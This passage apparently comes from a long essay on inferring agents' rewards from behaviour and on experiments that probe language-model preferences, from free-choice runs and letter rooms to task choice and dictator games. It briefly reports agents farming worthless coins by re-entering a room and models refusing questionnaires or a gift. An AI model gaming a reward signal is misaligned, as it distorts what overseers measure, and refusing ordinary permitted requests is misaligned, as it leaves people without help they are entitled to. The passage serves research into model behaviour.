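f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′), with the sum over next states s′.

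Here v can be any function that assigns a number to each state, and it becomes the agent's value function. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves n numbers free.

This freedom makes it hard to tell whether an agent values an action itself or what comes after it. Suppose actions A and B lead to different rooms, where the agent collects one more reward and the episode ends. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.34, picking A 95% of the time means A is worth 1 point more than B in total. A may give the full extra point immediately, or it may give 0.1 more immediately and lead to a room that gives 1 more, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.

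Lowering γ to 0.5 separates these two cases. The agent still picks B 5% of the time if A's whole advantage is immediate, but 14.6% of the time if most of it comes later, because A's advantage then shrinks to 0.6. About 120 choices at each setting give an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If we lowered γ only to 0.89, the rate would rise from 5% to 5.14%, and we would need about 300,000 choices at each setting for the same chance.

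Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent faces the same reward under two discount factors, or in two environments where its actions lead to sufficiently different places, the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the method fails when shaping the reward by one potential in the first environment and by another in the second produces the same shaped reward, because the observer then can't tell whether the original or the shaped reward is the true one.

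A task with a fixed end can also help us infer rewards. At the last step, the agent has no later choices to prepare for, so its behaviour shows its immediate rewards, provided that we know what it receives for finishing in each state. Cao and colleagues prove that watching the policy change as the end approaches can determine the whole reward up to a constant, if the reward stays the same over time and the agent's actions give it enough different routes through the states. This generalises the last-pass test for the agent at the empty room.

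Knowing the floor doesn't satisfy Cao and colleagues' assumption, because a floor isn't an entropy bonus. Applying their formula to an ε-greedy agent can lead an observer to infer a strong preference that the agent doesn't have. With λ set to 0.34 and a gap of 1 point, the formula correctly gives B no intrinsic reward. If the gap rises to 10 points and the agent still picks B 5% of the time, the formula gives the same 1-point difference, so the observer concludes that B has an intrinsic reward of 9.

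A designer who knows ε can subtract the random draws before applying the formula. Here the draws account for every choice of B, so nothing is left. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the formula shows that B is worse but not by how much. If the agent combines a floor of 0.05 with softmax choice, subtracting the draws leaves a rate of 2.6% for B, which the designer can use in the formula. The formula also requires λ, which designers know for agents they trained with an entropy bonus but not for rats.

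### When the behavioural model is wrong

Every method has to assume a behavioural model, so it matters how wrong that model can be. Skalse and Abate work this out for the three standard models, starting with the case where the model is right and the observer knows the discount factor and how the environment works.

If the agent chooses by softmax or has an entropy bonus, its behaviour stays the same when its reward is shaped with a potential, or when reward is moved between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. For example, if an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, an observer can't tell whether the first room gives a reward of 1 and the second 0, or the other way round. Neither change affects how the reward ranks policies in that environment. If the agent acts optimally, more reward functions fit the same behaviour, because the observer sees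 which actions are best but usually can't rank the others.

This remaining ambiguity matters if the environment changes. If the action now always leads to the first room, it earns 1 point under one of the two rewards and 0 under the other. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward inferred in one environment can rank policies in the opposite order to the true reward in another, even if the two environments differ only slightly. This is compatible with the results of Cao and colleagues, who combine two environments and assume that the reward doesn't depend on the outcome of an action.

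Skalse and Abate then ask which agents an observer can mistake for the assumed kind and still get a useful reward.

| Assumed model | Identifies the best actions | Ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | only if the model is exactly right | generally not, even if the model is right |
| Softmax | for any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | only if at most the temperature is wrong |
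| Entropy bonus | no simple rule known | only if at most the bonus's weight is wrong |

Assuming that an agent acts optimally doesn't work if the agent is ε-greedy. An ε-greedy agent gives every action a minimum probability, so the observer has to conclude that all actions are equally good in every state.

The softmax model works better, because the agent still takes its greedy action most often. If the agent's values are those of the optimal policy and it splits ties evenly, an observer who mistakes it for a softmax agent still identifies the best actions. But the observer can rank the other actions incorrectly. Suppose three doors give rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. With ε = 0.1, the agent takes the first door 93.3% of the time and each of the others 3.3% of the time, so the observer concludes that the second and third doors give the same reward.

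An observer who assumes plain softmax choice when the agent actually likes variety can get even the best action wrong. Suppose one room offers two options worth 1 point each and another offers a single option worth 1.1. With an entropy bonus of weight 0.34, the agent picks the first room about 60% of the time, and the observer wrongly concludes that the first room gives more reward.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for all three models, any error about the environment or the discount factor, however small, can lead to a badly wrong reward. An error about the floor can do the same if the agent has learned to allow for its own random actions, as with the detour at the cliff, because the floor is then in effect part of its environment.

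A designer who knows ε, γ and the environment can avoid this error by including all three in the model. This may be the main benefit of knowing the floor, since subtracting random draws from a record doesn't undo what the agent learned from them.

Small errors in the observed choice rates can also lead to the wrong inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model guarantees a roughly correct reward when the observed policy is slightly wrong. Their proof depends on rewards very close to zero, where a tiny error can reverse the apparent order of two options. They consider such rewards unlikely, so this result is less worrying than the one about the environment.

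### Reading the program

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest also using evidence about how the agent computes its decisions. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one hand would beat her, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She could fold, but she calls, matching his bet so that they compare cards.

She may have called because she wants to win money and has worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. These rewards are opposites, but either one explains the call.

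The two versions of Alice run different programs. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Someone could tell which reward she has by reading her program, but not from this decision alone.

The log of random draws in the empty-room tests provides the same kind of evidence. But the observer has to be sure what the parts of the program mean. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that reading Alice's code helps only if a variable named after her chance of winning really contains that chance. The variables in a trained neural network don't have names, so someone first has to find out what they represent.

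## Language-model agents without a task: preference, training habit or sampling noise

A deployed language model scores every token in its vocabulary and samples the next one from a softmax over those scores, usually with no exploration floor. Developers or users set the sampling temperature, T, when they run the model, separately from any entropy control during training.

A uniform floor on token probabilities would damage the text. With ε = 0.01, a 500-token answer would contain about five tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, most of them nonsense in context. Developers often exclude unlikely tokens instead by setting a top-p limit. With a limit of 0.9, the program samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9.

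If an agent with no task starts writing about consciousness, an ε floor is unlikely to be the reason. Sampling may have led to the topic by chance on this run. Pretraining on human text, or later fine-tuning, may have made the topic a habit. Something in the prompt may have suggested it. Or the agent may have a stable preference for the topic and give something up to pursue it. Whether it would give something up is hard to check because a deployed model receives no extrinsic reward, so experimenters have to invent a substitute, such as coins.

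Setting the temperature T to zero is the nearest equivalent of the floor-removal test, because the model then always picks the most likely token. If the first token decides whether an agent writes philosophy (70% of runs at T = 1) or code (30%), the agent writes philosophy in 98.6% of runs at T = 0.2 and in all of them at T = 0.

However, temperature zero can also hide an agent's most common activity. Suppose that at temperature 1 an agent opens with "Let's" in 40% of runs and then always plans a coding project. In the other runs it opens with "I" (35%) or "What" (25%) and then always writes philosophy. It writes philosophy in 60% of runs, but at temperature zero it plans a coding project every time, because "Let's" is the most likely opening. Repeated runs at temperature zero are close to copies of one another, so their agreement is little evidence of stability. To test stability, experimenters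 have to change the wording, the order of the options or the price.

### Eighteen runs without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told six models that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and the agent's final answer in one cycle became a private note to itself in the next. The agent could store and search notes and write to a human operator, who replied only when the agent made contact. It could not run code. The setup resembles the free-choice measure for people, but without magazines or puzzles to choose from.

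Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In "systematic production", the agent set itself a project. One o3 agent designed a search algorithm based on ant colonies, wrote code for it and looked for bugs by reasoning through the program. In "methodological self-inquiry", the agent experimented on itself. A Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by writing to the operator, but it started by reading its notes. In "recursive conceptualization", the agent philosophised about its own nature. An Opus agent moved from the Ship of Theseus to theories of consciousness.

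| Model | Patterns in three runs | Listed temperature | Messages to operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | production in all three | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | production in all three | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | one of each | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | philosophy twice, self-experiments once | 0.15 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | self-experiments twice, philosophy once | 0.2 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | philosophy in all three | 0.2 | 7.7 |

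Three of the six models each followed a single pattern in all of their runs. If we shuffled the 18 labels at random among the runs, three or more models would each have a single label across their runs only about 1.2% of the time. The differences between models are probably real, though Szeider doesn't report that a second person classified the runs. The consistency within a model is less impressive because the temperatures were low and the prompt was always the same.

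Grok's three runs ended in three different patterns, although at a temperature of zero they should have started almost identically. Rounding differences on the provider's servers could have separated them, as could the operator's replies. The provider may also not have applied the setting, since some reasoning models don't accept a temperature setting.

The prompt may have caused part of the behaviour. It described the agents as "designed for continuous exploration" and required them to choose what to explore. They had only their notes and an operator to turn to, which left few subjects besides general knowledge and their own situation. The operator also contributed. When an Opus agent asked about the "win condition" of their exchange, the operator mentioned being mortal, and the agent went on to write about how finitude creates meaning. All nine runs of the three models that wrote to the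 operator most were about the agent itself, but this focus could have either caused the messages or resulted from them.

What a model does without a task can depend heavily on the tools it has. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to write about anything they liked, and another model labelled 84% of the 400 essays "contemplative". The researchers then gave the models a command line and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures such as Mandelbrot sets, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. A model that writes about stillness when it can only write may therefore have no particular preference for the subject.

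Small experiments also make it hard to tell the effect of a prompt from sampling noise. In the deliberately humorous paper *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues offered eleven agents a $5 card to spend as they wished. Seven refused, some citing rules about payment details, which looks like a habit from fine-tuning. One browser agent gave the money to a digital-rights group when it had access to a security researcher's profile, and to Doctors Without Borders when it didn't. The researchers attribute the difference to the profile, but they ran each condition only once, and an agent that chose between the two charities by coin flip would also give different answers half the time.

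### Four rooms of letters

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared models' stated preferences with their behavior. They first asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, using three wordings, 100 times each at a temperature of 1.0. Claude Sonnet 4 mentioned consciousness 80 and 79 times in the two wordings that asked what it would "most like" to discuss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers depended more on the wording, and its mentions of AI fell from 78 in one wording to 39 in another.

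They then built a virtual environment with four rooms off a hallway. Each room held 20 letters on one theme:

- topics that the model had named as its interests;
- coding problems;
- repetitive tasks, such as making lists;
- criticism and belittling remarks about the model.

The program shuffled the rooms and letters for each session. Each session began with a tour in which the agent saw the first 25 words of every letter. After that, the agent could move, read a letter, return to the hallway or wait, and it automatically replied to each letter it read.

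In free exploration, the agent paid nothing. In the cost condition, it learned after four letters that it had 200 coins and that entering a room now cost coins: 20 for its favourite topics, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 2 for criticism. In the reward condition, it started with no coins and earned them by entering rooms: 2 for favourite topics, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 20 for criticism. Each of the three models had ten sessions per condition, for a total of 90. Sessions lasted 20 minutes for the two Claude 4 models and 10 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

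| Model and condition | Favourite-topic letters per session | Critical letters per session | Average share on favourite topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, free | 4.6 | 2.0 | 42% |
| Opus 4, costs | 6.0 | 4.4 | 36% |
| Opus 4, rewards | 3.6 | 3.3 | 33% |
| Sonnet 4, free | 9.8 | 2.3 | 55% |
| Sonnet 4, costs | 3.8 | 3.6 | 28% |
| Sonnet 4, rewards | 2.5 | 4.6 | 25% |
| Sonnet 3.7, free | 2.7 | 2.4 | 26% |
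| Sonnet 3.7, costs | 3.3 | 2.8 | 27% |
| Sonnet 3.7, rewards | 2.3 | 5.8 | 19% |

An agent that picked rooms at random would average 25%. In free exploration, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were each about five or more standard errors above that, so sampling noise can't explain their choices. Their choices also matched their stated preferences. Sonnet 3.7 had stated interests too, but it read letters from all four rooms about equally.

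The price results are harder to interpret. Tagliabue and Dung point out that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 still started with their favourite topics in 80% of the cost sessions, but the models made that choice before any prices existed. The averages also include the first four letters of every session, which came before the prices too. If the models chose those four as they did in free exploration, about a third of Opus 4's later letters were on its favourite topics, compared with about a sixth of Sonnet 4's. On this rough estimate, only Opus 4 kept its preference once the prices applied.

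The prices were also a weak test of preference. An agent paid once to enter a room and could then read every letter in it, although Sonnet 4 failed to grasp this. Every final balance that Tagliabue and Dung recorded for Opus 4 was at least 128 of its 200 coins. The coins bought only entry, and nobody had told the agents to save them. A stronger test would let agents buy something useful, such as more reading time, and raise the price of the favourite room in steps. With only one price per room, we can't tell what price would have made Opus 4 stop paying.

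Rewards changed behaviour more. Sonnet 3.7 went in and out of the criticism room, collecting an average of 1,150 coins, which takes at least 57 entries in ten minutes. Opus 4 did something similar in a few sessions, but in another it stayed in the hallway and wrote that it needed to resist the temptation to collect coins. Even useless points can influence a model's behaviour, perhaps because it learned to collect points in games and training tasks.

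Some behaviour that looked like preference may have come from the program. Opus 4 spent long periods reflecting instead of reading, but the program invited all agents to write a diary entry every 30 seconds. Sonnet 4 often stopped reading and drifted into repetitive reflections on a feeling of completion. Tagliabue and Dung suspect it had lost track of how many letters remained, because the program kept only its last 100 actions.

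They wanted to study welfare, assuming that it goes along with satisfying preferences, but they are unsure whether they measured the models' welfare at all. They also note that models may not treat a cost as something bad. Their sample was also selective, because most commercial models they tried for a second experiment, a questionnaire, refused to answer between 80% and 100% of the time. Training had discouraged those models from describing themselves in emotional terms.

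### Reports that change with the wording

The questionnaire had 42 statements about autonomy, purpose and other aspects of wellbeing, with possible total scores from 42 to 294. Tagliabue and Dung gave each statement to a fresh copy of the model. They ran the whole set once at temperature zero and 20 times at 0.7, then repeated this with irrelevant changes to the prompt.

Temperature made little difference to the Claude models. Opus 4 scored 183 at temperature zero and averaged 178 at 0.7, with a standard deviation of about 5. Changing the prompt made a much larger difference. Opus 4's average rose to 204 when the prompt asked for the answer in a code block, and Sonnet 3.7's rose from 210 to 253 when an unrelated dialogue came before each question. Answers to each version of the prompt stayed consistent from run to run, so the scores would have looked like a stable trait if Tagliabue and Dung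 had used only one version.

In *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2026) tested whether a model's reports change with its situation. Four models had to submit data to a program that rejected every attempt for a new reason, so all 80 runs failed. At each step, the agent rated how unpleasant the situation was from 1 to 7. In half the runs, it also had a tool described as clearing its "internal buffers", which did nothing. Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after agents used this tool. A neutral status check had little effect.

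The agents may have written whatever fitted the latest message, or the message may have changed some internal state that they reported correctly, as with a placebo in people. Szeider argues that behaviour alone can't show which happened, and that such reports are no guide to the state of the task in either case. This makes the agreement that Tagliabue and Dung found between words and actions weaker evidence of preference. A model's stated interest and its choice of room are both text it generates, so one tendency to write about consciousness could produce both.

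### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues avoided self-reports by making models carry out the tasks they chose. A model saw two options, named one on the first line of its answer and then began the work. In one experiment, both options were the same kind of task, but one was twice as long. Some tasks were tedious (sorting words, converting temperatures and writing Roman numerals) and others were creative (including metaphors and crossword clues). When tedious and creative tasks of equal length were compared, models usually picked the shorter version more often for the tedious ones. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models.

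In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. This feature lowered a question's rating by 310 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. That gap corresponds to models choosing an otherwise similar question about 86% of the time.

Option order had a large effect on several models. In the question experiment, six of the 20 models favoured one position so strongly that they would choose the question in that position at least 76% of the time if the questions were equally attractive. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and estimated the position effect separately, which keeps it out of the ratings.

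*Social Priors* (2026) describes a more direct method. It showed the model every pair of tasks in both orders and avoided sampling noise by reading the model's probabilities for the letters A and B. Suppose a model picks a task with probability 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The log-odds are ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 and ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.4, which average to about 0.9. Without the position effect, the model would therefore pick that task about 71% of the time.

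Wang and colleagues report that Anthropic also tests which tasks its models choose and publishes the results in the system cards released with Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos. The tests cover how harmless, helpful, difficult and urgent a task is, and how much agency it allows. This evidence is useful because a developer can test every new model, but it comes from a single company and does not show how other developers' models compare.

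It is unclear whether the choices come from training habits. Wang and colleagues argue that many of them are emergent, because developers have no obvious reason to train a model to avoid tedious work. But they had no access to versions of the models from before fine-tuning, so they couldn't see when the choices first appeared. For their result on "leisure", they took texts that models had written freely, had a model invent questions that would lead to such texts, and found that models almost always preferred those questions. This may simply be because a model that easily produces a certain kind of text is likely to pick the question that leads to it. All their experiments ran at a temperature of 1.0, and no choice carried a penalty beyond the work itself.

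### Fitting a utility function

Economists have gone further and fitted formulas to what models choose. In a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, used the dictator game. One player offers the other a share p of a sum of money, and keeps all of it if the other refuses. A purely selfish player should therefore offer nothing. They modelled the value of an offer as

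v(p) = (1 − p) − α max(1 − 2p, 0) − β max(2p − 1, 0),

where α is the dislike of getting more than the other player and β the dislike of getting less. The model's choices then follow a softmax over these values.

Below an even split, raising the offer by one percentage point costs the player making it 0.01 but narrows the gap between the players by 0.02, so giving more is worthwhile if α, the weight on that gap, is above 0.5. The fitted α was about 2.3 for Mistral Small 3.2, which implies an even split, and about 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick, which implies keeping everything. Cook and colleagues cite human averages below 0.5 for both weights.

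These preferences look stable across different sums of money, which made almost no difference, but a change of perspective could change them greatly. Mistral Small 3.2 recommended an offer of about 6% when it advised a player, but offered about 29% when the prompt addressed it directly as a player and about 51% when the prompt described the game from outside and asked it to take the player's role. Disguising the game as a currency trade with the same payoffs moved many offers towards zero, and those of both Llama 4 models fell to zero.

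Part of the apparent generosity may come from textbook knowledge. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40–50%. That reasoning makes sense in the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but it is irrelevant here. Cook and colleagues think the currency version works partly because it makes the model rely less on the research literature. In a more complicated job-search task, the models were even less consistent, and nearly all of them sometimes accepted a wage below the unemployment benefit they were already receiving.

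A utility function fitted in one setting may still predict something elsewhere. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had three open-weight models play three games that set the agent's own payoff against the other player's payoff, equality and the environment. Leaving out terms for short-sighted planning and repeating earlier moves, their choice rule combines softmax choice with uniformly random lapses at a rate ε. The lapse rate has the same form as an exploration floor, but the researchers estimate it from the choices instead of imposing it. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and gave each model 100 situations per game, ten times each. The repeats help to tell lapses from softmax choice, which rarely picks a very bad action.

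The preferences that Abels and colleagues measured with standard questions and simple allocation tasks did not consistently predict what the models did in the games, but functions fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others. This is better evidence of a preference than a single favourite answer, because the situations varied how much of one goal the agent had to give up for another. However, most of the agents had instructions in their prompts about what to value, and the fitted preferences broadly followed them.

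### Consistent choices and consistent imitation

A sceptic can accept all of these regularities and still deny that the models prefer anything. Human text often describes sorting as boring and consciousness as fascinating, and a model that imitates that text well will repeatedly make the same choices. Szeider takes this view of his own 18 runs and considers training on human writing the most plausible explanation. Cook and colleagues fit utility functions to language models but state flatly that the models don't want anything.

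The reply is that a functional preference doesn't depend on where it came from. Wang and colleagues use "preference" for a stable disposition to choose one thing over another and take no position on experience. The stricter definition also requires the agent to give something up for its choice. If Opus 4 keeps choosing letters about consciousness when it has to give up more to get them, across many wordings and room orders, then it has a preference in this sense, even if it learned it by imitation. I think this reply is correct, but nobody has yet tested Opus 4 or any other model that thoroughly.

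Imitation also makes the price test less informative than it was for simulated agents. A student network that copied a teacher's random moves could be identified because it made them just as often when they lost it more reward. A language model is trained on text about people who buy less when prices rise, so it can imitate the response to a price as well. Its behavior at a new price then depends on whom it is imitating. In tests by Cook and colleagues, Gemma 3 normally offered nothing in the dictator game. Adding a short description of a fictional person to the prompt raised its offers, and the choice of person accounted for about two-thirds of the variation. For the other models tested this way, the choice of person accounted for less than 6%.
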